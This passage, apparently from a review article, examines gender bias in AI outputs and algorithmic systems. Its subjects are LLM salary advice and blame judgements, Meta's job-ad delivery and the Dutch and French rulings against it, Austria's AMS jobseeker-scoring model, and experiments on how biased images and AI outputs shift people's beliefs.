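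That average depends heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a gap of $15,915, compared with $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B. Each model received 20,000 requests, so without Claude, the average for the remaining three models would be only about $2,500. Born and colleagues put more weight on the consistent direction of the gap than on the average.

The models also ranked 25 terms a candidate could negotiate. The odds of ranking remote or hybrid work higher were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was almost the same. Company shares and relocation help ranked higher for men. The terms the models prioritised for women were generally those that 500 surveyed US adults associated with caregivers, while the terms prioritised for men were generally those they associated with breadwinners (rank correlation of magnitude 0.71).

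One objection is that the models may be predicting real preferences, since women may on average value flexibility more than men do. Born and colleagues reply that applying even an accurate group average to someone who has not mentioned children or working hours is discrimination. They add that these preferences partly reflect the caring responsibilities and career penalties women expect. The objection also does little to justify the salary gap, because a preference for flexible hours is not a reason to open with a lower figure when the candidate has not asked for flexibility.

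Candidates would find it hard to notice the difference, because a woman who asks a chatbot for advice doesn't see what it would have told a man. An employer, by contrast, can compare the offers it makes to men and women. The study did not test whether people follow the advice.

### Replies to hedged and direct prompts

Users can reveal their gender through how they write. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, tested features that earlier research found more often in women's English: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "lovely", and "we" instead of "I". The study used 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once with these features and once more directly, without them.

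The four models tested (GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model) generally gave plainer and less formal responses to the women-associated versions. The difference was clearest in emails and job applications. Van Koevering and Field also describe these responses as shorter, but word counts differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails. Adding a man's or woman's name had no effect. Names did change the salary advice in the Harvard and MIT study, so a name may affect a model's output in some tasks but not others.

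The models could be copying the style of the request. The researchers measured how well the complexity of a prompt predicted the complexity of GPT-4's reply, and found that it explained at most 34% of the variation, and usually much less. They conclude that copying cannot account for the difference, but this doesn't follow. Replies vary for many reasons, including the subject of the email. If the two styles of prompt accounted for only 2% of the total variation, copying could explain all of that 2% and still be a weak predictor overall. Better evidence for their conclusion comes from a separate test, which found that hedges and similar words carried over from the prompts explained only part of the difference.

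The rewritten prompts also exaggerate how people normally write to chatbots. In WildChat, the collection of real conversations that supplied the requests, only 5.1% of prompts contained hedges and 0.66% contained tag questions, but the experiment added several of these features at once. Its results apply to anyone who writes that way, including men, and do not measure the average difference between the replies women and men receive.

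Plainer text is not necessarily worse, and many people would prefer it in an email. Van Koevering told Dunham that an AI judge usually rated the replies to the direct prompts as more authoritative and competent. Those ratings don't show whether colleagues would agree.

### Harsher judgements of men

Women do not always fare worse than men. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, built GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 conflicts in which the narrator has behaved badly and asks for an opinion. In one, a narrator who keeps bees with a partner spends the money for winter sugar on something else. The researchers wrote each scenario without gender, then added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" and adjusted the words for the partner.

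All ten models judged men more harshly than women in conflicts between partners. They put the full blame on men about 23 percentage points more often and used more punitive and less empathetic language toward them. In public disputes, such as arguments at work, the average gap in full blame was only about six points. The table gives the share of replies that put all the blame on the narrator.

| Model | Partner conflict, man | Partner conflict, woman | Public dispute, man | Public dispute, woman |
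|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro classified the replies, and GPT-5.4 found gaps in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the narrator's gender, and they mostly agreed with the classifications.

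Every couple in the partner conflicts was a man and a woman, so swapping the narrator's gender also swapped the partner's, a flaw that the public disputes avoid. It is therefore unclear whether the models were harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an October 2026 study that separated the two effects using 11,270 disputes from Reddit. Across four models, the odds of blame were 9% to 52% lower when the person being judged was a woman, and 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman. Protectiveness towards women may therefore explain much of the gap between partners, while the smaller gap in public disputes must come from the narrator's own gender.

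The gap in full blame was larger for invasions of privacy (26 points) than for minor violence (19 points). If men's aggression towards women is more likely to cause serious injury, that might justify a gap for physical violence, but not a larger one for invasions of privacy. Si and colleagues also found that letting models reason before answering did not consistently reduce the gap, although reasoning had greatly weakened Claude's stereotypes in the word-matching test.

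### What the audits predict about employers and councils

These audits mostly cover the United States, India, Japan and one part of London. They leave out most of Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, and even the Indian job advertisements were in English. Local practices could change the results. Rozado notes that CVs in China, Japan, South Korea and several Middle Eastern countries customarily state the applicant's gender, and adding this information increased the models' preference for women. In a language such as Spanish, removing the name may not hide an applicant's gender, because a job title like *ingeniera* reveals it.

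About 2% of the Indian advertisements openly requested a man or a woman, a practice many countries prohibit. Llama 3.1 recommended a man for 87% of the advertisements that requested men and a woman for 90% of those that requested women. An otherwise unbiased model could therefore still reproduce an employer's discrimination. The salary study's results may not transfer easily to countries where the law guarantees parental leave, because leave is less of a bargaining point there.

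A laboratory audit can show that a model is capable of treating people who differ only in gender differently, but the gap may not be the same size in real decisions. Employers rarely choose between two equally good candidates. If a model scored women one point lower on a 100-point scale and an employer interviewed everyone with at least 80, the penalty would exclude only women who would otherwise have scored between 80 and 81. It would matter more in a large pool with many applicants close to the cut-off.

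The product built around a model can affect hiring decisions more than the model's default gender preference does. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi instructed Llama 3.1 to adopt different personalities, the share of women it chose ranged from 11% as a disagreeable recruiter to over 95% as one very open to new experiences. An employer's own instructions could have a similar effect, so an audit needs to use the same instructions, documents and type of decision as the employer. Even then, the audit would cover only people who applied and would miss those who never saw the job advertisement.

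## Job advertising and job-centre scoring in use

People can apply for a job only if they know about it, and on social media the platform's software selects which users see a job ad. An employer who advertises on Facebook writes the ad, sets a budget and describes an audience, for example everyone within 25 kilometres of Utrecht. The eligible audience is everyone who fits that description and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. If the budget is too small to show the ad to all of them, the software selects which of them see it.

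### The auction for each user

When an eligible user opens Facebook, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to score each ad:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's content, including its text and image. Employers generally set a budget, and Meta's software bids for particular users without reporting the bids.

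If a click is worth $2 to an employer and the software predicts that 2.2% of men and 1.8% of women will click, an ad with a quality score of zero has a total value of 4.4 cents for a man and 3.6 cents for a woman. The ad wins if its total value exceeds that of the best competing ad, which varies from one auction to the next.

| Value of the best competing ad | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Men in the audience |
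|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 cents | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Anywhere from 2 to 6 cents | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The table assumes that every value in the range is equally likely, that equal numbers of men and women are online and that the budget doesn't run out. If the ad were shown in proportion to predicted clicks, its audience would be 55% male. The auction can turn a 0.4-percentage-point gap in predicted click rates into an audience of nine men for every woman, but only when the competing ads are worth about the same as this one.

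The software also learns from users' clicks. If it underestimates women's interest in mechanic jobs and therefore rarely shows them the ads, it collects little data that could correct the estimate.

### If women's attention costs more

An ad can reach mostly men even if the software predicts that everyone is equally interested. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes a field test in which Lambrecht and Tucker advertised careers in science and technology. They meant the targeting to be gender-neutral, but more men than women saw the ads. One possible reason is that other advertisers pay more to reach women, so a job ad with the same bid for everyone loses the auction more often when the viewer is a woman.

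In the earlier example, suppose the job ad is worth 4 cents for every user, while the best competing ad is worth 3.1 to 4.1 cents for men and 3.6 to 4.6 cents for women. The job ad wins 90% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women, so 69% of its audience is male. Correcting the click predictions would not even out the audience, because they are already equal for men and women.

Higher prices for showing ads to women would push every job ad towards men. They can't explain why some ads reach mostly women, although they could weaken the skew in those ads and strengthen it in ads for traditionally male jobs. To separate the effect of prices from that of the delivery algorithm, researchers target different job ads at the same audience at the same time, so that all the ads face the same competition. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues did this on Facebook with ads for jobs such as lumberjack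 and taxi driver. The ads still reached audiences skewed by gender and race, and the researchers traced this to Facebook's delivery algorithm.

### Tests in six countries

Global Witness, a non-profit that investigates companies, bought Facebook ads for real vacancies without targeting either gender. Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation that worked with Global Witness, said the ads used gender-neutral pictures and wording. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* lists tests in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa. The combined figures below come from MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, and the British figures come from Global Witness.

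| Job | First British test | Six countries combined |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men | 90.9% men |
| Nursery nurse or preschool teacher | 95% women | 78.6% women |
| Pilot | 75% men | No combined figure |
| Psychologist | 77% women | No combined figure |

Some results differed by country. Duffy and Dotto (2023) reported for CNN that women made up 45% of the people who saw the pilot ad in South Africa, but only 39% of those who saw the psychologist ad in India. In Europe and South Africa, the psychologist ad reached more women than men. Global Witness also ran ads in Indonesia, but Facebook could not identify the gender of many users, so the Indonesian results are of little use.

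The 39% female audience in India does not necessarily mean that the software treated psychology as a man's job. If women made up a third of the eligible audience there, the ad reached them slightly more often than their share predicts, whereas if they made up half, it reached them less often. The same uncertainty applies to every percentage in the table, but it can't explain the contrast between jobs. No single gender balance among Facebook users could produce audiences that were 96% male for mechanics and 95% female for nursery nurses in the same country.

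AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes an earlier experiment in which the non-profit advertised six jobs in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland. It targeted the ads only by location, which Facebook and Google require advertisers to specify. Every ad used the masculine form of the job title, even for nurses and child care workers, so grammatical gender could not account for differences between the jobs. But each ad had a picture related to the job, and if a picture attracts more clicks from one gender, the software may learn to show it to that gender more often. Gender-neutral pictures, like those Bannor describes, rule out this explanation.

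### Pizza and grocery deliveries

A platform could argue that a gender skew in who sees a job ad reflects qualifications. If most trained mechanics are men, software that looks for suitable applicants will show a mechanic's job mostly to men. The reason for the skew matters under US law, which lets employers advertise according to genuine job requirements but not according to gender.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed their audit to address this objection. They advertised pairs of similar jobs at companies whose workforces differ in gender. For example, delivering pizza for Domino's requires much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but most Domino's drivers are men and most Instacart drivers are women. They ran the two ads in each pair at the same time for the same audience, so the number of women online and the competing ads should have affected both equally.

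The test measures the difference in the share of women between the two audiences. If 40% of the people who see the pizza ad and 55% of those who see the grocery ad are women, the 15-point difference is evidence of a skew that qualifications do not explain. If both audiences were 40% female, the audit would find no such skew, even though most viewers were men.

On Facebook, the audiences differed in line with the gender balance of each company's workforce. On LinkedIn, the researchers found no statistically significant skew. The LinkedIn result is less certain because the platform does not tell advertisers the gender of the people who see their ads, so outside auditors have to infer it. Still, the contrast suggests that platforms can choose audiences automatically without skewing them by gender.

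Piotr Sapieżyński, who worked on the earlier Facebook study but not this one, praised the audit's design in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). He said that selling cars and selling jewellery, another pair of jobs in the audit, might require different qualifications, but that the differences between the two delivery jobs were negligible.

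The audit rules out qualifications as the explanation more convincingly than it identifies a cause. Women might be more likely to click on a grocery company's ad because they know the company, in which case the platform's predictions of clicks could be accurate, but they still wouldn't predict who can do the job. Facebook also lets advertisers choose whether to maximize the number of viewers or the number of clicks or other actions, and choosing clicks can skew the audience if men and women respond differently. Imana and colleagues note that it is unclear who would then be legally responsible, because the employer chose the objective but the platform decided how to pursue it.

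### The Dutch decision

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job ads to Dutch users. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann brought the case.

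Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, summarises the reasoning. Showing job ads on Facebook is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must provide it without discriminating by gender. The Global Witness tests were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to refute. The complainants therefore did not have to prove how the algorithm worked, which would have been almost impossible without access to it.

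Meta acknowledged that a user's gender can be one of the algorithm's inputs, but did not show that this input had no stereotyping effect. The Institute concluded that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds, and that Meta had not shown it was doing so. Under this reasoning, a platform that fails to check for stereotyping can break the law even if it does not intend to favour men or women.

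Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, published in October 2026. The complainants' tests also showed some ads reaching certain age groups more than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Institute said Facebook must revise its algorithm, but the decision is not legally binding. If the case reached a court, the judges would have to consider the Institute's findings. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in AI, told CNN that the Dutch data protection regulator could fine Meta or order changes to the algorithm.

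### The French decision and Meta's response

On 10 October 2025, France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, similarly found that Meta's system treats Facebook users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect discrimination. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the decision in early November.

The ombudsman gave Meta three months to fix the problem. It can make recommendations, set deadlines and publicise a refusal, but it can't impose a fine by itself. Anadolu Ajansı's account of both cases, published about a year after the French decision, mentions no penalty or change to the algorithm. So far, the two decisions have established what regulators think the law requires, but they have had no reported effect on which users see which jobs.

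Other complaints have had no reported result either. Global Witness complained to two British regulators, which were still investigating in June 2023. In the United States, an organisation of women truck drivers filed a charge with the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The charge alleges that Meta discriminates against women and older people when it decides who sees job ads (Gupta Wessler, *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination*, 2022).

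### Where Meta's restrictions apply

Meta usually answers such complaints by saying that employers can't target job ads by gender. Its rules also prohibit targeting by age and require job ads to cover a radius of at least 25 kilometres. According to Meta, these restrictions apply in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories, a list that does not include India or South Africa.

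The restrictions stop an employer from deliberately excluding women, but they don't resolve the complaint about delivery, because they don't determine who in the eligible audience sees an ad. Global Witness didn't select a gender for its ads and still got audiences that were overwhelmingly male or female, including in France and the Netherlands, where the restrictions were already in force.

| Measure | Controls | Where it applies to job ads |
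|---|---|---|
| Targeting restrictions | The audience an employer may choose | US, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories |
| Variance Reduction System | Which eligible users see the ad | US |

Meta has a system that adjusts ad delivery, which it introduced under a legal settlement in the United States. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness told CNN it was "outrageous" that Meta had not made the same changes worldwide.

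### The Variance Reduction System

In 2022, Meta settled a case in which the US Department of Justice accused it of discrimination in housing ads. It agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an ad with the eligible audience and adjusts delivery to bring the two closer. The settlement covers only housing, but Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

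The comparison counts impressions, meaning each time an ad appears to a user. For gender, the variance is

½ × (|men's share of eligible impressions − men's share of the ad's impressions| + |women's share of eligible impressions − women's share of the ad's impressions|)

If women account for 50% of eligible impressions but 35% of an ad's impressions, the variance is

½ × (|0.50 − 0.65| + |0.50 − 0.35|) = 0.15

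Matching the eligible audience would require shifting 15 of every 100 impressions from men to women. Meta has to keep the gender variance at or below 0.10 for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and at or below 0.05 for 84.5% of them. A mechanic ad whose audience was 90.9% male would have a variance of about 0.41 if men and women made up equal shares of the eligible audience.

Eligible shares depend on both the number of eligible people and how many ads they see. If 100 eligible men each saw 60 ads in the past month and 100 eligible women each saw 40, women would count as 40% of the eligible audience. An ad with 40% of its impressions among women would then have no variance, although half of the eligible people are women. The formula leaves out impressions for users whose gender Meta does not know.

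Once an ad is running, the system measures its variance at intervals and raises or lowers the bid for particular users. In the auction example, raising the $2 bid to $2.44 for women would make the ad worth about 4.4 cents for them, the same as for men. Meta says the software that makes these adjustments does not receive any individual's gender. It uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user to predict which change will bring the audience closer to the target.

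### What outside tests of the system found

Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the first independent tests of the system on real ads. They couldn't switch it off for housing ads, so they used ads for other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses. They ran each ad once with a housing label, which activates the system, and once without. The audiences were lists of voters in North Carolina with equal numbers of Black and white women and men. They compared 36 pairs of ads, half for gender and half for race.

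The system clearly reduced racial skew, bringing the variance by race from above 0.10 to below 0.10 in all 18 pairs. Gender skew was much smaller to begin with. The variance was already under 0.05 in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system, so the tests are weak evidence of how it would handle an ad as skewed as the one for mechanics.

The researchers also had to estimate the eligible shares, which Meta does not disclose. As their estimate, they used the average audience of the ads with the system switched on, which assumes that the system works. Their results are good evidence that the system makes the audiences of different ads more alike, but weaker evidence that those audiences match Meta's actual target.

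The results were less encouraging for job ads. The researchers reran the hair product ad with an employment label and with a credit label, and compared the share of Black users in its audience.

| Label on the hair product ad | Black users in the audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The employment label had a much smaller effect than the housing label, which suggests that Meta applies a looser standard where the settlement does not bind it. But the comparison used only one ad, which did not advertise a job, and it measured race. No equivalent result exists for gender, so it remains uncertain how much the system helps women see job ads.

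Fairer delivery also cost advertisers more. Across the 36 pairs, the ads with the system switched on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, the audience became more balanced, but fewer people in both groups saw the ad. The researchers also tried a method that splits an ad's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The losses therefore came from how Meta built its system, and a more balanced audience doesn't require them.

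The settlement's targets can be met even when far more men than women see a job ad, because they count impressions rather than people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to the same woman would have an even split of impressions. The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. For race, 19% of ads may exceed the 0.10 limit. In a sample of 32,867 US political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions, so Meta could meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues present this as a loophole but do not claim that Meta uses it.

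An outside reviewer checks Meta's compliance, but Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the data. The reviewer recalculates the variance from that data and does not run test ads, so it can catch arithmetic errors more easily than errors in the data.

### Austria's formula for job prospects

Public employment services also decide who gets access to opportunities. In 2018, Austria's service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), announced a model that would predict jobseekers' chances of finding work and help advisers decide what support to offer. Unlike Meta, its developers published an example of the equation. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, list the number of points that each characteristic adds or subtracts. The total, s, becomes a probability through the formula

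probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

The example predicts whether someone will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months. The starting point is a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, no education beyond compulsory school, no health impairment and a service job, who lives in a district with a favourable labour market. He has worked for most of the past four years and has not been registered as unemployed in that time. His score is 0.10, which gives a probability of 52%.

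The model subtracts 0.14 for being a woman and, for women only, another 0.15 for having care duties. By comparison, it subtracts 0.70 for being 50 or older and 0.67 for a health impairment. An earlier period of registered unemployment in one of the past four years adds 0.65, perhaps because seasonal workers register regularly and soon return to work.

| Person, otherwise the same | No earlier registration | Registered in one earlier year |
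|---|---|---|
| Man under 30 | 52% | 68% |
| Woman under 30 | 49% | 65% |
| Woman under 30 with care duties | 45% | 61% |
| Man aged 50 or older | 35% | 51% |

The model places anyone with a chance above 66% in the high group. In the last column, the young man would be in that group, while a woman with the same record would be in the middle one, even though their predicted chances differ by only three percentage points.

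A lower score could have meant more help. The AMS planned to concentrate its support on the middle group, because it expected people in the high group to find work on their own. In this example, the deduction would have given the woman access to more support than the man. A father with care duties would have had no deduction, so he could have been placed in the high group and received less help than a mother in the same situation.

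The risk was greater for the low group, people with less than a 25% predicted chance of at least 180 days of work in two years. This prediction uses a separate equation. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes this group as receiving fewer of AMS's own programmes and being referred to an outside organisation. In a 2019 letter to Austria's equal treatment ombud, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus*, AMS wrote that these organisations would offer at least twice as much personal support and that jobseekers could choose whether to use them.

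Women were also, according to the letter, overrepresented in the middle group and underrepresented in the other two, especially the high one. One reason is that the model used 96 equations for different types of jobseeker and lengths of unemployment, and some of those for long unemployment added points for women. The 0.14 deduction that became the focus of the public debate comes from a single example.

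### Whether a description can discriminate

The AMS defended the deductions as a description of the labour market. In its data, women found work less often than men with otherwise similar characteristics, and care duties reduced women's chances of employment but not men's. The head of the service said the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The letter also notes that the choice of young men as the starting group did not affect the predictions. If the developers had started with women, the equation would have added points for men instead.

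That reply is mathematically correct, but it answers only the complaint that the model treated men as the norm. The difference of 0.14 remains whichever group is the baseline. If it exists partly because employers discriminate against women, the model records that discrimination as a characteristic of the jobseeker, which is an example of historical bias.

Allhutter and colleagues also dispute that the model was a neutral description. Its developers chose which data to use, which characteristics to include and how to divide people into categories. For example, the model recorded care duties only as present or absent, so a mother whose partner did half the childcare got the same deduction as one who did all of it. The researchers argue that such a model presents unemployment as an individual problem and hides causes such as a shortage of jobs.

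The service told the ombud that at least 80% of the people in the high group found the predicted amount of work, and that at least 85% of those in the low group did not. By these figures the predictions were useful overall, but the dispute remains unsettled because the figures do not show whether errors were equally common for women and men. Up to one in five people in the high group also needed more help than the model suggested.

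Leaving gender out of the scoring equation would not necessarily have removed the gap, because the strongest predictor was a person's employment history, and someone who had spent years caring for children would have fewer days of work on record. A job centre could use the same low score to justify either extra training for women or a decision that training would be wasted on them. Whether a system should reproduce existing inequality at all is a separate dispute.

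### Five years in court

The model never came into regular use. The AMS began sorting jobseekers in a test phase in late 2018, but told the ombud in April 2019 that it had not yet treated anyone differently as a result. Advisers would have had to use the model from 1 January 2021, according to the judgment of Austria's Higher Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023).

| Date | Decision |
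|---|---|
| August 2020 | The data protection authority bans the model |
| December 2020 | The Federal Administrative Court rules for the AMS |
| December 2023 | The Higher Administrative Court orders a new review |
| September 2025 | The Federal Administrative Court rules for the AMS again |

Austria's data protection authority objected that the employment service's scoring project had no adequate legal basis and amounted to prohibited automated decision-making. The main question in court was how much the score would influence advisers. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court finally accepted that advisers kept full control over decisions and could override the model. The court did not allow another ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary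 one.

The case concerned data protection law, so the ruling does not establish that deducting points from women complies with equal treatment law. The ruling also relied on the advisers' formal power to overrule the model. Nobody could measure how often they would have done so, because the model never entered regular use.

Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, concludes that the ruling supports continued use of the model, but the AMS had already deleted everything in autumn 2020. The ban that year also covered storing and processing the data. The AMS lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million. After the ruling, AMS head Johannes Kopf said the service would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. He added that anyone building such a system today would probably use AI instead of the regression equations.

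## Experiments on people who see the outputs

Many researchers claim that skewed outputs both reflect a society's gender norms and strengthen those norms in the people who see them. Testing whether outputs strengthen norms requires experiments that show people different outputs, then ask them to report their beliefs or make a decision. Early experiments mostly used image search, where an algorithm ranks existing pictures. Newer ones use image generators and writing assistants.

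### Searches for "person" in 52 countries

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) first examined whether image search results reflect a country's gender inequality. In August 2021, a research assistant searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries, using a service that made each search appear to come from that country, and counted the women and men in the first 100 results. Another assistant repeated the procedure for 52 countries in November. Neither knew the hypothesis. The researchers chose "person" because it has a single form even in languages with grammatical gender, such as Spanish (*la persona*).

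Men made up a larger share of the results in countries with greater gender inequality, as measured by a World Economic Forum index of work, education, health and political power. The correlation was 0.47 in August and 0.50 in November, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation. About 90% of the people in the results for Hungary and Turkey were men, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland and 30% in Belgium. Whether a language had grammatical gender made no reliable difference. Hungarian, Turkish and Finnish all lack it, yet Finland's results had a much smaller share of men than the other two countries' results.

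These correlations are consistent with inequality shaping the images, but they can't establish that it does. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for women's share of each population, but countries also differ in wealth and in who publishes online. Countries with a common language share many web pages, so the 52 countries provide fewer than 52 independent observations. If images influence beliefs, they could also contribute to inequality, which could explain part of the correlation.

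### Wigmakers and gem cutters

Vlasceanu and Amodio ran three experiments with a total of 395 Americans to test whether the images influence people. The experiments used four jobs that few people know: chandler, draper, peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary (gem cutter). Participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, looked at a mock page of Google images, and answered again.

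In the main experiment, with 130 people, each page showed either 90% men, as in the Turkish results, or equal numbers of women and men. Participants initially expected men in all four jobs. After a balanced page, 58% of answers named a woman, compared with 31% after a mostly male page. The difference came from the balanced pages, since the mostly male pages did not significantly change people's initial answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that balanced images weaken a bias than that skewed images strengthen it.

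Another experiment compared pages showing 90% men with pages showing 70% women. This time the mostly male pages made people's answers more male, but the mostly female pages shifted answers about three times as far towards women. People who already expect a man have less room to shift towards men.

Participants also chose between photographs of a man and a woman for each job. They picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after seeing a balanced page than after seeing a mostly male one. This is a large effect for a single page of pictures, but people are easy to influence about unfamiliar jobs. If nine of ten wigmakers on a page are men, it's reasonable to conclude that most wigmakers are men, but not that a particular man would be the better wigmaker. Participants saw the page and made their choice in the same session, so the experiments do not show how long the influence lasted.

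### Googling familiar jobs

Familiar jobs are a harder test of whether outputs change people's beliefs, because people already have beliefs about those jobs. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay and colleagues in which image results shifted people's perceptions of the gender balance in occupations by about 7%.

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared the influence of images and text. They first collected up to 100 Google images for each of 3,495 kinds of people, which the later study of age and gender also used. Their scale runs from −1 (all faces female) to +1 (all male). For text, they measured how close the words for these kinds of people were to male and female words in an embedding trained on Google News. The average was 0.14 for images and 0.03 for text. Across 685 occupations, the average was 0.15 for images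 (about 57% men) and 0.08 in the US census (54%).

The comparison with the census is easier to interpret than the one with text. An image score is a share of faces, but a text score is a position along a gender direction, which the researchers rescaled so that "guy" scored +1 and "chairwoman" −1. They got similar results with other ways of rescaling, but the statement that male bias is over four times stronger in images than in text has no simple meaning. Images were closer than text to public opinion. On average, images showed the categories as more male than people consider them by 0.025, while text showed them as less male by 0.084.

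In March 2022, 423 Americans took part in the experiment. Each looked up 22 occupations and uploaded either a picture from Google Images or a description from Google News. As in the later experiment on age, a control group looked up unrelated things. After each search, participants rated an occupation on the same scale from female to male.

On average, the image group's associations were 0.06 stronger than those of the text and control groups, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible). The text group did not differ from the control group. The pictures people uploaded were more gendered than the texts by 0.42, which is much larger than the resulting difference in beliefs. The groups differed much more on some occupations, such as "model", which averaged −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

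Random assignment makes this good evidence that searching for images changed the ratings, but it doesn't show that they became less accurate. The measure counts any move away from zero as more bias, even for a job done mostly by women.

The researchers tested whether the effect lasted with an Implicit Association Test linking men with science and women with the liberal arts. Immediately after the search, the image group showed more implicit bias than the control group, but its difference from the text group could be due to chance. Three days later, only the image group still differed from the controls. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive because implicit scores varied more between their experiments than stated beliefs did. They report no three-day result for stated beliefs, so we don't know how long the 0.06 shift lasted. The later experiment on age also found only a small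 effect.

### From people to AI and back to people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether a bias can pass from people to an AI system and then to other people. Their main experiment did not involve gender. In each trial, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

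| Who judged the faces | "More sad" answers |
|---|---|
| First group of 50 people | 53% |
| Neural network trained on their answers | 65% |
| New group of 50 people, working alone | 50% |
| New group, average while working with the network | 56% |
| New group, last round with the network | 61% |

The people in the new group gave their own answer before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its latest answer. When other people's answers replaced the network's, no bias developed, partly because people's answers were less biased than the network's. Participants also trusted the network more, changing their answer in 33% of disagreements with it but only 11% of disagreements with a person.

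The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a three-point tilt towards "sad", its answers had the same tilt, but when they trained it on random labels with that tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. If the pictures don't help predict the label, the most accurate guess is always the more common label, so the network gives that answer every time even if the majority is small. A language model that always picks the most likely word exaggerates small majorities in the same way.

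An accurate algorithm can also improve people's judgment. In a separate task, people judged the direction of moving dots more accurately after working with one. A biased algorithm influenced them just as much, but they underestimated its effect.

Telling people that an answer came from AI increased its influence on their judgements of faces, but the label may matter less for statements about gender. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked Spanish speakers to judge biased statements based on Google's autocomplete suggestions, alongside unbiased facts written by people. Telling participants that some of the material was AI-generated did not change how much they agreed with the statements or their reaction times. The researchers suggest that people may examine AI content less critically, but the lack of a difference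 does not support this.

### Generated pictures of financial managers

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races hold about 44% of these jobs.

In each trial, participants picked the most likely financial manager from six faces. They then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and chose again from the same six faces.

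| Face chosen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% |

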